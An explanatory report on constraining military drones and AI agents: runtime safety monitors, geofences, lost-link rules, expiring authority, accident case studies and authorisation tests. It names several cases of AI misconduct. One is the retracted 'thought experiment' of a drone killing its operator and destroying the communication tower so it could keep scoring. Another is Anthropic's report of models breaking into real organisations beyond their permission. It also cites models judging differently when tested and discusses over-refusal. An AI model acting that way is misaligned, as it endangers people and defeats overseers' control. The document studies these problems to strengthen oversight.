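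Staff need to consider these distances when they draw the boundaries. The aircraft needs about 318 metres, twice its turning radius, to turn round in still air, so in a corridor 300 metres wide it could not turn back at that speed and bank without crossing a boundary. It would need another way out, such as flying on to a wider place.

### Flight tests on a modified F-16

In September 2024, engineers tested a monitor of this kind on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for experiments. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports fourteen test scenarios over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break its limits.

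Their system blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre instead of switching suddenly from one to the other:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command*

The value of *λ* depends on the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre now. When that margin is large, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks to zero, *λ* rises to 1 and the backup takes over completely.

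The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and did not cross its geofence, even when the pilot tried to roll towards it. It exceeded its limit of 4 g, four times the normal force of gravity, by fractions of a g, because the engineers had capped only the command and the aircraft did not respond exactly as their simplified model predicted. Setting the cap slightly below the real limit could fix this. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits, because the engineers had chosen to leave the pilot some control there.

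The mathematical guarantee applies only to the model, which ignores wind. The omission may matter little for a fast jet, but a wind of 10 metres per second is a third of the search aircraft's airspeed. Engineers who put the same software on a small drone would need to add wind to the model or leave much larger margins.

These flights tested the monitor against a person, although the X-62A can also fly under AI control. When it does, an older system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. In April 2026 the Air Force moved closer to enforcing a commander's limits. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force article by Kohler, describes tests of rules to stop autonomous vehicles from violating limits set by their users. DefenseScoop (2026) adds that the experiment used a third party's autonomous agent to evaluate the rules.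 Kohler does not report the results.

An aircraft may also need several monitors, and their commands can conflict. NASA has worked on a design for small drones that combines a geofence, ground-collision avoidance and forced landings. If the geofence monitor commands a left turn toward a hill, the system needs a rule for which monitor takes priority. NASA ranks human safety first, then property, then the mission. A military commander might accept that ranking for a survey flight but want a different one for a drone that is protecting troops.

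### Software that overrides the pilot

The US Air Force lets software take control from pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up at the last moment.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

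Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says on its undated page *Auto GCAS* that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, perhaps because the pages were written at different times. Either figure is a good record, given that ground collisions had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin.

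The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second was that it not interfere with the pilot, and their third was that it prevent collisions. For example, it must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. The designers feared that pilots would switch it off if it kept pulling up when there was no danger, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough.

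In a 1995 study, researchers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then counted an activation of the collision avoidance system as nuisance-free if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. Lyons, Ho and colleagues later interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust. The researchers also warned that pilots who trusted the system too much might fly more recklessly.

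Getting the timing right is much harder in light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the system for these aircraft in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a report for the FAA. The system prevented 98.5% of collisions across more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when they replayed 3,377 hours of recorded flights, it would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour, with at least one unnecessary activation on over 30% of flights.

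Many of these activations came near runways, where light aircraft normally fly low. In one month's data, switching the system off inside rectangles around the runways raised the share of flights without any activation from 40% to 66%. The researchers had to estimate some of each aircraft's movements from its broadcast position and speed, so a system with better data might do better.

False interventions are a problem even on an uncrewed aircraft. A monitor that keeps turning the armed drone away from the coast road could leave the ships without warning of a launcher. The drone's operators might then widen its limits or turn the monitor off, as pilots annoyed by false interventions might do with Auto GCAS.

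Designers also have to decide whether a person may overrule the monitor. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog on early tests in which pilots could always override the ground-collision system. An aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude if the pilot overrode the system in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds, and the testers came to think that full override gave less protection. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for Auto GCAS still let the pilot interrupt a recovery and switch the system off. For a geofence around a city, a commander might reasonably require two people to change the limit, since the monitor may need to catch the operator's own mistake.

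### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor can very reliably check the drone's speed, height and position against fixed limits, but it is much less useful when those limits are wrong.

If the recognition software on the coast-road drone mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a missile launcher and gives it a similarity score above the limit, the monitor lets the attack go ahead. To catch the error, the monitor would need another way to recognise a launcher, and no simple formula exists for that. A second recognition program might help, but it might make the same mistake if engineers trained both programs on similar pictures.

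The problem also affects civilian vehicles. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. Designers normally forbid a monitor to use the output of the machine-learning software it checks, because its errors could spread to the monitor. Bansal and colleagues work out conditions under which a monitor can use that output and keep its safety guarantee. Their work concerns vehicle safety and does not show how to prove a target's identity, such as whether a lorry is a launcher.

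False position data can defeat a geofence just as completely. If an enemy broadcasts fake satellite signals that shift the drone's estimated position by two kilometres, the monitor will keep the drone inside the wrong area. Engineers can compare the satellite position with other sensors and reject impossible jumps, but an enemy may shift the position slowly enough to pass those checks.

How a monitor should handle bad data depends on its job. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a bad recovery could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. A geofence monitor that did nothing would let the drone carry on with no enforced boundary. It would be better for the drone to stop attacking and, if it can, fly home without relying on the faulty sensor.

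A monitor also cannot correct a badly chosen limit, such as the one that compared each lap of the coast road only with the lap before. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a related result for self-driving vehicles. When researchers introduced random faults into the high-level commands, a monitor that checked only the vehicle's own safety was not enough to keep the mission correct, so they added a check on the commands themselves. A similar check should help with the coast-road patrol, but only if someone has specified in the software that the warning must arrive within 25 minutes.

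### What to do when the link fails

Even sound limits no longer matter once headquarters has cancelled the mission. A drone that is out of contact then follows whichever of the four basic lost-link rules its operators loaded before launch.

| Rule | When it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: circle at a set point and try to reconnect | Short interruptions in safe airspace | The drone burns fuel, and an enemy may find it |
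| Return: fly a stored route home | The mission can wait and the route is likely to stay clear | Jamming ends the mission, and the route may have become unsafe |
| Continue: carry on under the last order | The task is short and the situation is unlikely to change | The drone keeps going after a cancellation |
| End the mission: land, ditch or self-destruct | A stray drone would be worse than a lost one | The drone or its wreckage may hit someone or fall into enemy hands |

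Operators can combine these responses. The search aircraft might circle for five minutes, then fly home, and ditch in the sea if it cannot reach the airfield. Operators also have to choose how long a silence must last to count as a lost link. If the threshold is two seconds, every hill between the aircraft and the ground station may interrupt the search. If it is ten minutes, the aircraft can fly 18 kilometres at 30 metres per second before the rule takes effect. With no limit on its course, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,000 square kilometres by then.

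If headquarters cancelled the search at two o'clock and the order was due to run until three, an aircraft following the "continue" rule could cover another 108 kilometres without authority. Holding or returning would end the search sooner, but it would also end a search that headquarters had not cancelled if the antenna had simply broken. All four rules are triggered by loss of contact, so they apply in the same way whether or not the search has been cancelled.

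An armed drone can have separate rules for flying and shooting. After losing contact, it could keep patrolling but stop attacking, or attack only a target that an operator had already chosen. The US directive's rule on stopping or seeking operator input is somewhat similar.

### Authority that expires unless renewed

Commanders can give a drone authority for only a short time and renew it by radio, so that even if a cancellation order doesn't reach the drone, its authority runs out soon after the renewals stop. Computer engineers use a similar arrangement, called a lease, to stop a disconnected machine from holding on to shared data indefinitely.

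If each renewal lasts *T* minutes, the last one expires at most *T* minutes after headquarters withdraws the authority and stops sending renewals. If *T* is ten, an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second could travel at most 18 kilometres under the old authority, or slightly further if its clock was slow. A munition that had already started its final dive might also be unable to stop, so the commander should allow for the time an attack takes to finish.

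If a weapon's authority to attack doesn't have to be renewed during a mission, its fuel may determine how long it can keep looking for targets. The Harpy can search for radars for up to two and a half hours outside any operator's control, according to *Taming Killer Robots* (Cook 2019). Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, proposes time and geography as two of three factors for judging whether people have meaningful control over a weapon. Requiring renewals would limit both, because a weapon authorised for a shorter time can't travel as far before its authority to attack expires.

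International law already requires some weapons to stop working after a set time. A 1907 Hague convention forbids navies from laying unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. A 1996 treaty protocol on landmines requires most anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and to have a backup that deactivates them if they don't. Neither rule lets the user extend the period by radio, but both cover weapons that nobody can recall.

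Each renewal message should give its expiry time, for example "valid until 14:10". If it gave only a duration, such as "valid for ten minutes", an enemy could record it and replay it later to a drone that headquarters was trying to stop. The message should also identify the version of the order it renews, so that a drone with yesterday's airspace limits does not get another ten minutes to use them. The flight home needs its own permission, or the drone will have no authorised way to leave when its authority to search or attack runs out.

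Someone also has to decide whether a person must approve every renewal. A commander who renews each of six drones every five minutes makes 72 decisions an hour, and most people would soon start approving them without looking. It is probably better for a computer to send the renewals while a person watches the mission and can stop all the renewals at once. That person needs good information about the mission, or the automatic renewals will prolong a bad order.

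#### Jamming

Ordinary radio faults are fairly easy to deal with. If headquarters sends a renewal every minute and each lasts ten minutes, the drone loses its authority only after missing ten in a row. Even if 30% of messages were lost at random, the chance of losing any particular ten in a row would be about one in 170,000.

Messages blocked by an enemy are not lost at random. The militia could disarm all six drones without hitting any of them by jamming every renewal for ten minutes. Shortening *T* stops a cancelled mission sooner, but it also means an enemy can disarm the drones with less jamming. Cold War nuclear bombers had the same weakness, but their commanders accepted it because a mistaken attack would have been much worse than a missed one.

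How long authority should last without renewal depends on the mission. A drone hunting for launchers among civilian traffic should probably have authority that expires fairly soon, because traffic can change quickly and a mistake could kill civilians. A gun that shoots only at rockets falling on a passenger terminal needs authority that an enemy cannot easily interrupt. If marines are beside the gun, they can renew its authority through a cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

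In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and drones that can finish an attack on a chosen target after losing their link. The cable could carry renewals, but it limits the drone's range. Letting a drone finish an attack is easier to justify than letting it look for a new target, because a person has already chosen the target it is attacking.

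For the coast road, the commander might let the authority to attack last 30 minutes. The militia needs 25 minutes to get a launcher ready, so if it starts jamming as the launcher leaves its shed, the drone can still attack before the launcher fires. However, a drone that misses a cancellation could go on attacking for half an hour, or one and a half laps of the road. The militia could also still defeat the arrangement by jamming for half an hour before it brings the launcher out.

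The jamming would also stop the drone from warning the ships. Their captains should therefore treat several minutes of silence as a warning, and move out of range or prepare their defences while the drone still has authority to attack.

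## What accidents and tests show

On 2 August 2010, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter lost contact with its operators in Maryland. It was supposed to return to base if this happened, but it flew towards Washington instead.

### The Fire Scout that did not turn back

The Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter nearly 24 feet long and weighing up to 3,150 pounds, on a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, an annex of the Patuxent River air station. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off and that the helicopter veered northwest, away from the base. It flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators then switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed it at Webster Field.

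A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said the helicopter was out of contact for about 20 minutes and came within about 40 miles of Washington. At the same speed, it could have reached the city in about another 35 minutes. Admiral James Winnefeld, who was responsible for defending American airspace, watched from an operations centre. He recalled in CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down* that fighter jets were about to launch, and that officers were weighing whether to shoot the helicopter down or let it run out of fuel and hope it hit a farmer's field.

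The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which drew on reporting by Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine. If so, the routine and the command may each have worked in separate tests, because the fault appeared only when they coincided. Testers look for this kind of fault when they check how a system moves between operating states.

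The helicopter exceeded its authority, although no operator disobeyed an order. The plan specified its route and what it should do if the link failed, and nobody had authorised it to do anything else. A separate geofence monitor might have turned it back, because it would have needed only the helicopter's position and not the routine that failed.

The Navy pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours, and the spokesman said there had been no similar incident. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may sound. If a fault occurs at random at a steady rate, *n* hours without one rule out only rates above about 3/*n* per hour, with 95% confidence. A thousand hours without a fault are therefore compatible with a rate of almost three faults per thousand hours.

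The Navy restricted the helicopter's flights and changed the software. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* for the end of 2010 lists no significant software issues, but notes that engineers needed another software build to correct deficiencies found in flight tests. It also records new funding for studies on arming the helicopter.

A lost-link rule can also cause an accident by working as designed. Air Force Special Operations Command investigated the loss of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, whose link failed during take-off while the pilot was correcting a drift to the left. The software was designed to continue the take-off without a pilot if the drone detected no signal from the ground station while moving faster than 50 knots. It did so, but the drone kept drifting, left the runway, hit a sign and burned. The software did what it was authorised to do, and the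 fault was in what its designers had authorised.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, says commanders had deployed the batteries to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

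Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query to identify it, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the RAF board's findings. They include these contributory factors:

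| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Recognition criteria | Engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were very broad. |
| The Tornado's transponder | It had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no cockpit warning. |
| Identification codes | The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted check. |
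| Communications | Some of the battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery. |
| Training | Crews had practised against generic threats and not on recognising false alarms. |
| Airspace planning | The published route home took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. |

The crew had authority to fire because the aircraft's track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile and the rules of engagement allowed self-defence against one. US Central Command agreed and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The engagement was unintended but involved no deviation. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the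 Tornado if the crew had waited, but they had only about a minute to decide and had learned to fire early.

Broad criteria were especially dangerous because there were so many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. The same software would be much safer in a war where almost everything in the sky was hostile.

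#### The second aircraft

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch that killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Since both batteries used the same type of system, their agreement was probably much weaker evidence than it seemed.

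Whether this launch was authorised is less clear. The command centre ordered it, but NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a news report, quotes Central Command's finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated in the process". Central Command disciplined nobody, and the public summary did not identify the procedures. The order probably still gave the battery authority to fire if someone used the wrong wording on the radio, but perhaps not if someone skipped a check that had to come before the order.

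#### Who should have prevented it

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign, two of which were friendly aircraft. In an Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the problem to well before the war. Operational tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix this, and the crews' training and procedures did not take it into account. Successive upgrades had also turned the crews from operators into supervisors of an automatic system, but the Army had not changed how it selected or trained them. Each upgrade on its own may have seemed too small to justify rethinking the crew's job.

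The proposed remedies differ. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that the Army could not have prevented the shootdowns by improving its culture and structure, because the malfunction came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. Hawley blames both the design and the training.

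Giving operators more control might well have saved the Tornado, since even a short wait could have changed its classification. It is less likely to have saved White. People at two batteries and a command centre had all accepted the same wrong answer, so they needed information from another source, such as a working link to the aircraft controllers.

The US Navy had a similar accident in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence brief, but the responsible commander had not fully approved it and not every unit had received it. The data link that shares aircraft positions failed for about three hours, and commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain told investigators that the reassignment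 had surprised him. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had rejoined the carrier group only three days earlier and had taken no part in planning the mission.

Anyone comparing the cruiser's actions with "the approved plan" would first have to establish which plan that was. The same problem would arise with an autonomous escort ship, because if someone had loaded the afternoon's aircraft assignments into its software, they would have been wrong by the evening.

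### The gunship at Kunduz

The Patriot crews relied too heavily on their computers, but the American crew that attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 disregarded a targeting system that was, by the end, pointing at the intended building.

Major General William Hickman led the official inquiry. The military later published a redacted version of its report, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). The intended target was a government building about 400 metres from the hospital. Taliban fighters had seized the building, and Afghan troops working with US Special Forces wanted to retake it.

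General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, described the sequence to reporters in November 2015:

1. The gunship took off early to help troops who were thought to be under attack, so the crew missed their usual briefing and did not have the no-strike list.
2. The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved several miles away, which made their targeting system less accurate.
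3. They entered the correct coordinates, but the system pointed at an open field. They looked for a large building nearby that matched the description they had been given, and settled on the hospital.
4. When they flew closer again, the system pointed at the correct building. They kept to the description.
5. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list, but did not notice that the hospital was on it.

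The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds over half an hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*. The Pentagon concluded that "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures" caused the attack (KPBS, 2016).

Permission to attack one building did not cover another, so the gunship's crew exceeded their authority, although they thought they were acting within it. Mission command does not excuse them, because they did not depart from the order deliberately. A lieutenant who moves a platoon to protect a different road knows that this departs from the order and can explain why. The crew did not know they had changed targets, so an instruction to report every deviation would not have helped. The same instruction would not help with a drone whose software has mistaken a lorry for a missile launcher.

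Comparing the ordered coordinates with where the guns were pointing might have helped. The crew had some reason to doubt the coordinates, which had just led them to an empty field. But a 400-metre difference was a good reason to hold fire and ask, and a monitor could have been set to require that.

The military's view that the Kunduz hospital killings were not a war crime conflicts with some interpretations of international law, as The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) notes. Fourteen of the 42 dead worked for Doctors Without Borders (MSF), which said when the military released its findings that many questions remained unanswered.

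### What the accident record leaves out

These accidents became public because people died or because a helicopter flew towards the capital. Units might never report deviations that harm nobody, which is one reason senators have proposed an incident repository. Armed forces do not publish how often their systems change route or timing without trouble. A few known failures are therefore not enough to calculate a failure rate, and they may make deviations seem more likely to end badly than they are.

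Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn even from the famous cases. The Defense Science Board's full Patriot report is classified, and the board's members wrote that they often had too little data to establish exact causes. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary of the F/A-18 shootdown. The Navy does not appear to have published a full investigation of the Fire Scout flight, so the account of the badly timed command depends on press reports.

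The older systems also differ from those that armed forces are buying now. The Fire Scout was meant to follow stored instructions, and the Patriot software compared radar tracks with criteria that engineers had programmed, so neither accident is a good guide to how often a planner trained on data would choose a forbidden route.

A more recent crash provides only limited evidence, because the error was in flying the aircraft, not in deciding what its mission allowed. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed combat aircraft, crashed in California during its test programme. The Air Force and the manufacturer, General Atomics, attributed the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation" of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The company's president told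 Aviation Week that the fault came from a newly designed autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026).

### The drone that did not kill its operator

One of the best-known stories about a military AI exceeding its orders never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator when the operator refused approval. After trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's messages.

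Hamilton spoke as though this had happened. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation", so reporters had good reason to think the experiment was real. But on 2 June the Society added a correction to its website, which Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force had not run the simulation.

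The story illustrates why approval should be a hard limit rather than a preference. If approval affects only the score, the software may score higher by removing the person who refuses. But the story is not evidence that a drone has behaved this way, and it can't be used to estimate how likely one is to do so.

### Testing AI agents

Researchers have begun testing whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, follow military rules. Armed forces are exploring these models mainly for planning and advice, so the results apply less directly to software that flies a drone.

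*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions based on the law of war, the US rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. It measures how accurately models answer and how often they refuse, and reports critical gaps. Both measures matter to a staff officer. A model that refuses to discuss any attack will never recommend an unlawful one, but it also cannot help the officer decide whether to call one off.

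*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a model keeps to a rule over several hours, rather than just whether it knows the rule. It has models act as governments in a simulated conflict that unfolds day by day. It scores their choices of target against legal norms and measures the average and highest number of civilian deaths they are willing to accept. This design can reveal a model that becomes less careful as the conflict goes on, which a single question would miss. However, the simulated governments set their own policy, whereas a drone has to keep to one set by others.

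A more direct test of authorisation would give an agent an approved plan and a set of limits, then change something halfway through. For the search aircraft, the test might include these cases:

| Change during the test | Authorised response | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| The northern corridor closes, and the order allows any open corridor. | Leave by another open corridor | Circling until fuel runs low |
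| The northern corridor closes, and the order is to wait. | Circle and wait | Leaving by the eastern corridor |
| Headquarters cancels the search when it is 95% complete. | Stop and return | Finishing the last 5% |
| An unauthenticated message enlarges the search area. | Stay in the original area | Searching the new area |

Testers would need to count both unauthorised deviations and unnecessary stops. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by flying home whenever anything changed. To show with 95% confidence that an agent exceeds its authority less than once in 10,000 missions, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. They could do this in a simulator, but the result would apply to real missions only if the simulated ones were similar.

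Testers may also have to stop the agent from noticing the test. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) describes the difficulty. If models judge differently when someone is checking their values, a good score may not predict how they behave in an operation. Testers could vary how obvious the test is and see whether the answers change.

An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its AI models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. It added a fourth case in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to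 the open internet. It judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide this. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case, and a later search of 481 million found no others. The models had permission to attack simulated targets, and being told they were in a simulation did not extend that permission to real organisations. An armed drone launched on a live mission with its exercise settings still loaded could make the same mistake.

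## When an adjustment falls outside the approval: the tests compared

A drone on a live mission with exercise settings loaded has no authority to attack anything. Most departures from a plan are harder to judge, such as the detour taken by the casualty vehicle that Hepworth and colleagues imagined. The detour did no harm and the vehicle's commander approved it afterwards, but people who read the same order can still disagree about whether the vehicle was allowed to take it.

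### The casualty vehicle

In Hepworth and colleagues' story, a loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and bleeding. The soldier needs surgery immediately, but headquarters refuses to send aircraft because the enemy has anti-aircraft weapons nearby. Other soldiers could evacuate the casualty, but that would take them out of the fight. The commander decides to send an uncrewed ground vehicle.

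The vehicle's software offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily see the vehicle and might also find the rest of the unit. Another runs partly under trees, but debris often blocks it. The best-hidden route is so steep and narrow that the vehicle might run out of energy.

The commander picks the partly covered route, ranks concealment above speed and gives the order by voice. The vehicle must report immediately if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and "notify me with a recommendation" if leaving the route adds more than 5% to the total expected travel time. The vehicle repeats the mission and its main constraints back to the commander, as a human subordinate would.

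Slowing down to raise less dust adds 2–3% to the travel time, and the commander agrees to it. The detour round a fallen tree would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message about the detour, noting a higher risk of mechanical breakdown and that the casualty is stable, but the message does not get through. The vehicle then sends a second message, reporting that it is in a communications dead zone and is starting the detour immediately.

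The commander receives the notice when the vehicle is partway through the detour, notes that the vehicle has exceeded its risk threshold to serve the wider mission, and replies "Detour approved". The vehicle delivers the soldier to the field hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues do not give the length of the trip. If it should have taken 60 minutes, the percentages come to only a few minutes:

| | Share of the trip | Time |
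|---|---|---|
| Driving more slowly | 2–3% | 1.2–1.8 min |
| Threshold in the order | 5% | 3 min |
| Detour | 7% | 4.2 min |
| Both delays, if they add up | 9–10% | 5.4–6 min |

The 7% could already include the delay from slower driving, in which case the two should not be added together. The detour itself would then have added only 4–5%, or 2.4–3 minutes, and the vehicle would never have crossed the threshold. The order is unclear about whether slower driving counts. It refers to delay that results from leaving the planned route, so driving slowly along the route should not count, but it also refers to the total travel time. An engineer would have to choose one meaning before the software could apply the order.

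Even if the detour crossed the threshold, the order required only notice and a recommendation, whereas Hepworth and colleagues treat 5% as the limit of the vehicle's authority. Their reading has some merit, since people normally make a recommendation so that somebody else can accept or reject it. A lieutenant who received this order would probably understand it as "ask me first". But the commander could easily have written that requirement into the order, and did not.

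Failing to report is also a different fault from exceeding one's authority. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019), a Naval War College paper, describes the collision between the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the merchant ship ACX Crystal near Japan on 17 June 2017, which killed seven sailors. The officer in charge of the bridge had authority to steer the destroyer, but Navy procedures required the officer to call the captain in that situation. The officer did not call, and would have broken the reporting rule even if the ships had missed each other. The casualty vehicle, by contrast, tried to report but could not.

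Asking again would also have taken time. If the vehicle had driven back for two minutes to find a signal, waited one minute for an answer and then returned to the tree, it would have spent five minutes getting permission for a 4.2-minute detour.

### Five tests

There appears to be no agreed test for whether a machine's adjustment was within its authority. The published material supports at least five, although nobody seems to have set them out together. Two, the letter of the order and the commander's intent, come fairly directly from the sources. The tests of material change, direction, and prior testing are pieced together from rules that officials and lawyers wrote for other purposes.

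#### The letter of the order

Under this test, a change is authorised if the words of the order allowed it. The casualty vehicle passes only if "notify" means telling someone about the change rather than getting permission for it.

The letter of an order matters most when the order states what to do if the system can't stay within its limits. Deveraux reads US policy as setting a strict default for autonomous weapons. On this reading, a weapon that can't do its job within its parameters may not change its mission or carry on under a broader intent. It must get new guidance from a person, and if it can't, it must destroy itself or return to base. Deveraux acknowledges that this burdens units with poor communications.

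The Department of Defense's own rule about stopping or getting operator input applies to engagements, not whole missions, and does not mention self-destruction or a return to base. A drone that broke off an attack and resumed its patrol would comply with that rule, but might not comply with Deveraux's stricter version.

Neither version applies to the casualty vehicle, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. If Deveraux's version did apply, the vehicle would have had to drive the wounded soldier back to the battle.

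#### The commander's intent

Under the intent test, a change is authorised if it serves the purpose of the mission and respects the other limits on the subordinate. Armies call this standard disciplined initiative when they apply it to people. Hepworth and colleagues sum up the commander's intent as saving the soldier's life, maintaining cover and avoiding delay. The detour served all three better than waiting at the tree, so it was authorised under this test.

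The detour passes less clearly if the new path endangered someone else. The commander chose a covered route partly to protect the rest of the unit. A detour that brought the vehicle out beside another platoon's hiding place might have saved one soldier by exposing the thirty hiding there.

#### Material change

This test is whether the facts have changed so much that a person needs to make a new judgement about the law or the mission's risks. The United States gave an example in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks. An attack on an authorised target can still be "unintended" if the facts change significantly between the authorisation and the attack, for instance because negotiators agree a cease-fire. The machine would have done what its operator told it to do, but the operator would no longer want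 the attack.

The Geneva draft's bar on material changes to a weapon's mission parameters has a similar purpose, and so does the Pentagon's "substantially differ" rule for modified weapons. None of these texts goes as far as applying the idea to a single detour.

The casualty vehicle was not being used in an attack, so Article 57's rules on attacks did not require a new decision about the detour. The detour may still have required a new decision about risk. The commander had already turned down the steep route, which was hard on the vehicle, and the detour also made a breakdown more likely. If the vehicle had broken down in the dead zone, the soldier might have died there while nobody knew where to look. That risk was a better reason to consult the commander than the detour exceeding the threshold by 1.2 minutes.

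#### Direction

A change that reduces the use of force should need less authority than one that extends it. This test draws on the legal duty to call off certain attacks and on the American rule about ending engagements. Neither requires a weapon to find another target.

The test does not help with the casualty vehicle, which used no force. It could be widened to cover whether a change puts more or fewer people at risk, but it would then depend on the same guesses about the detour as the intent test.

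#### Tested and foreseen

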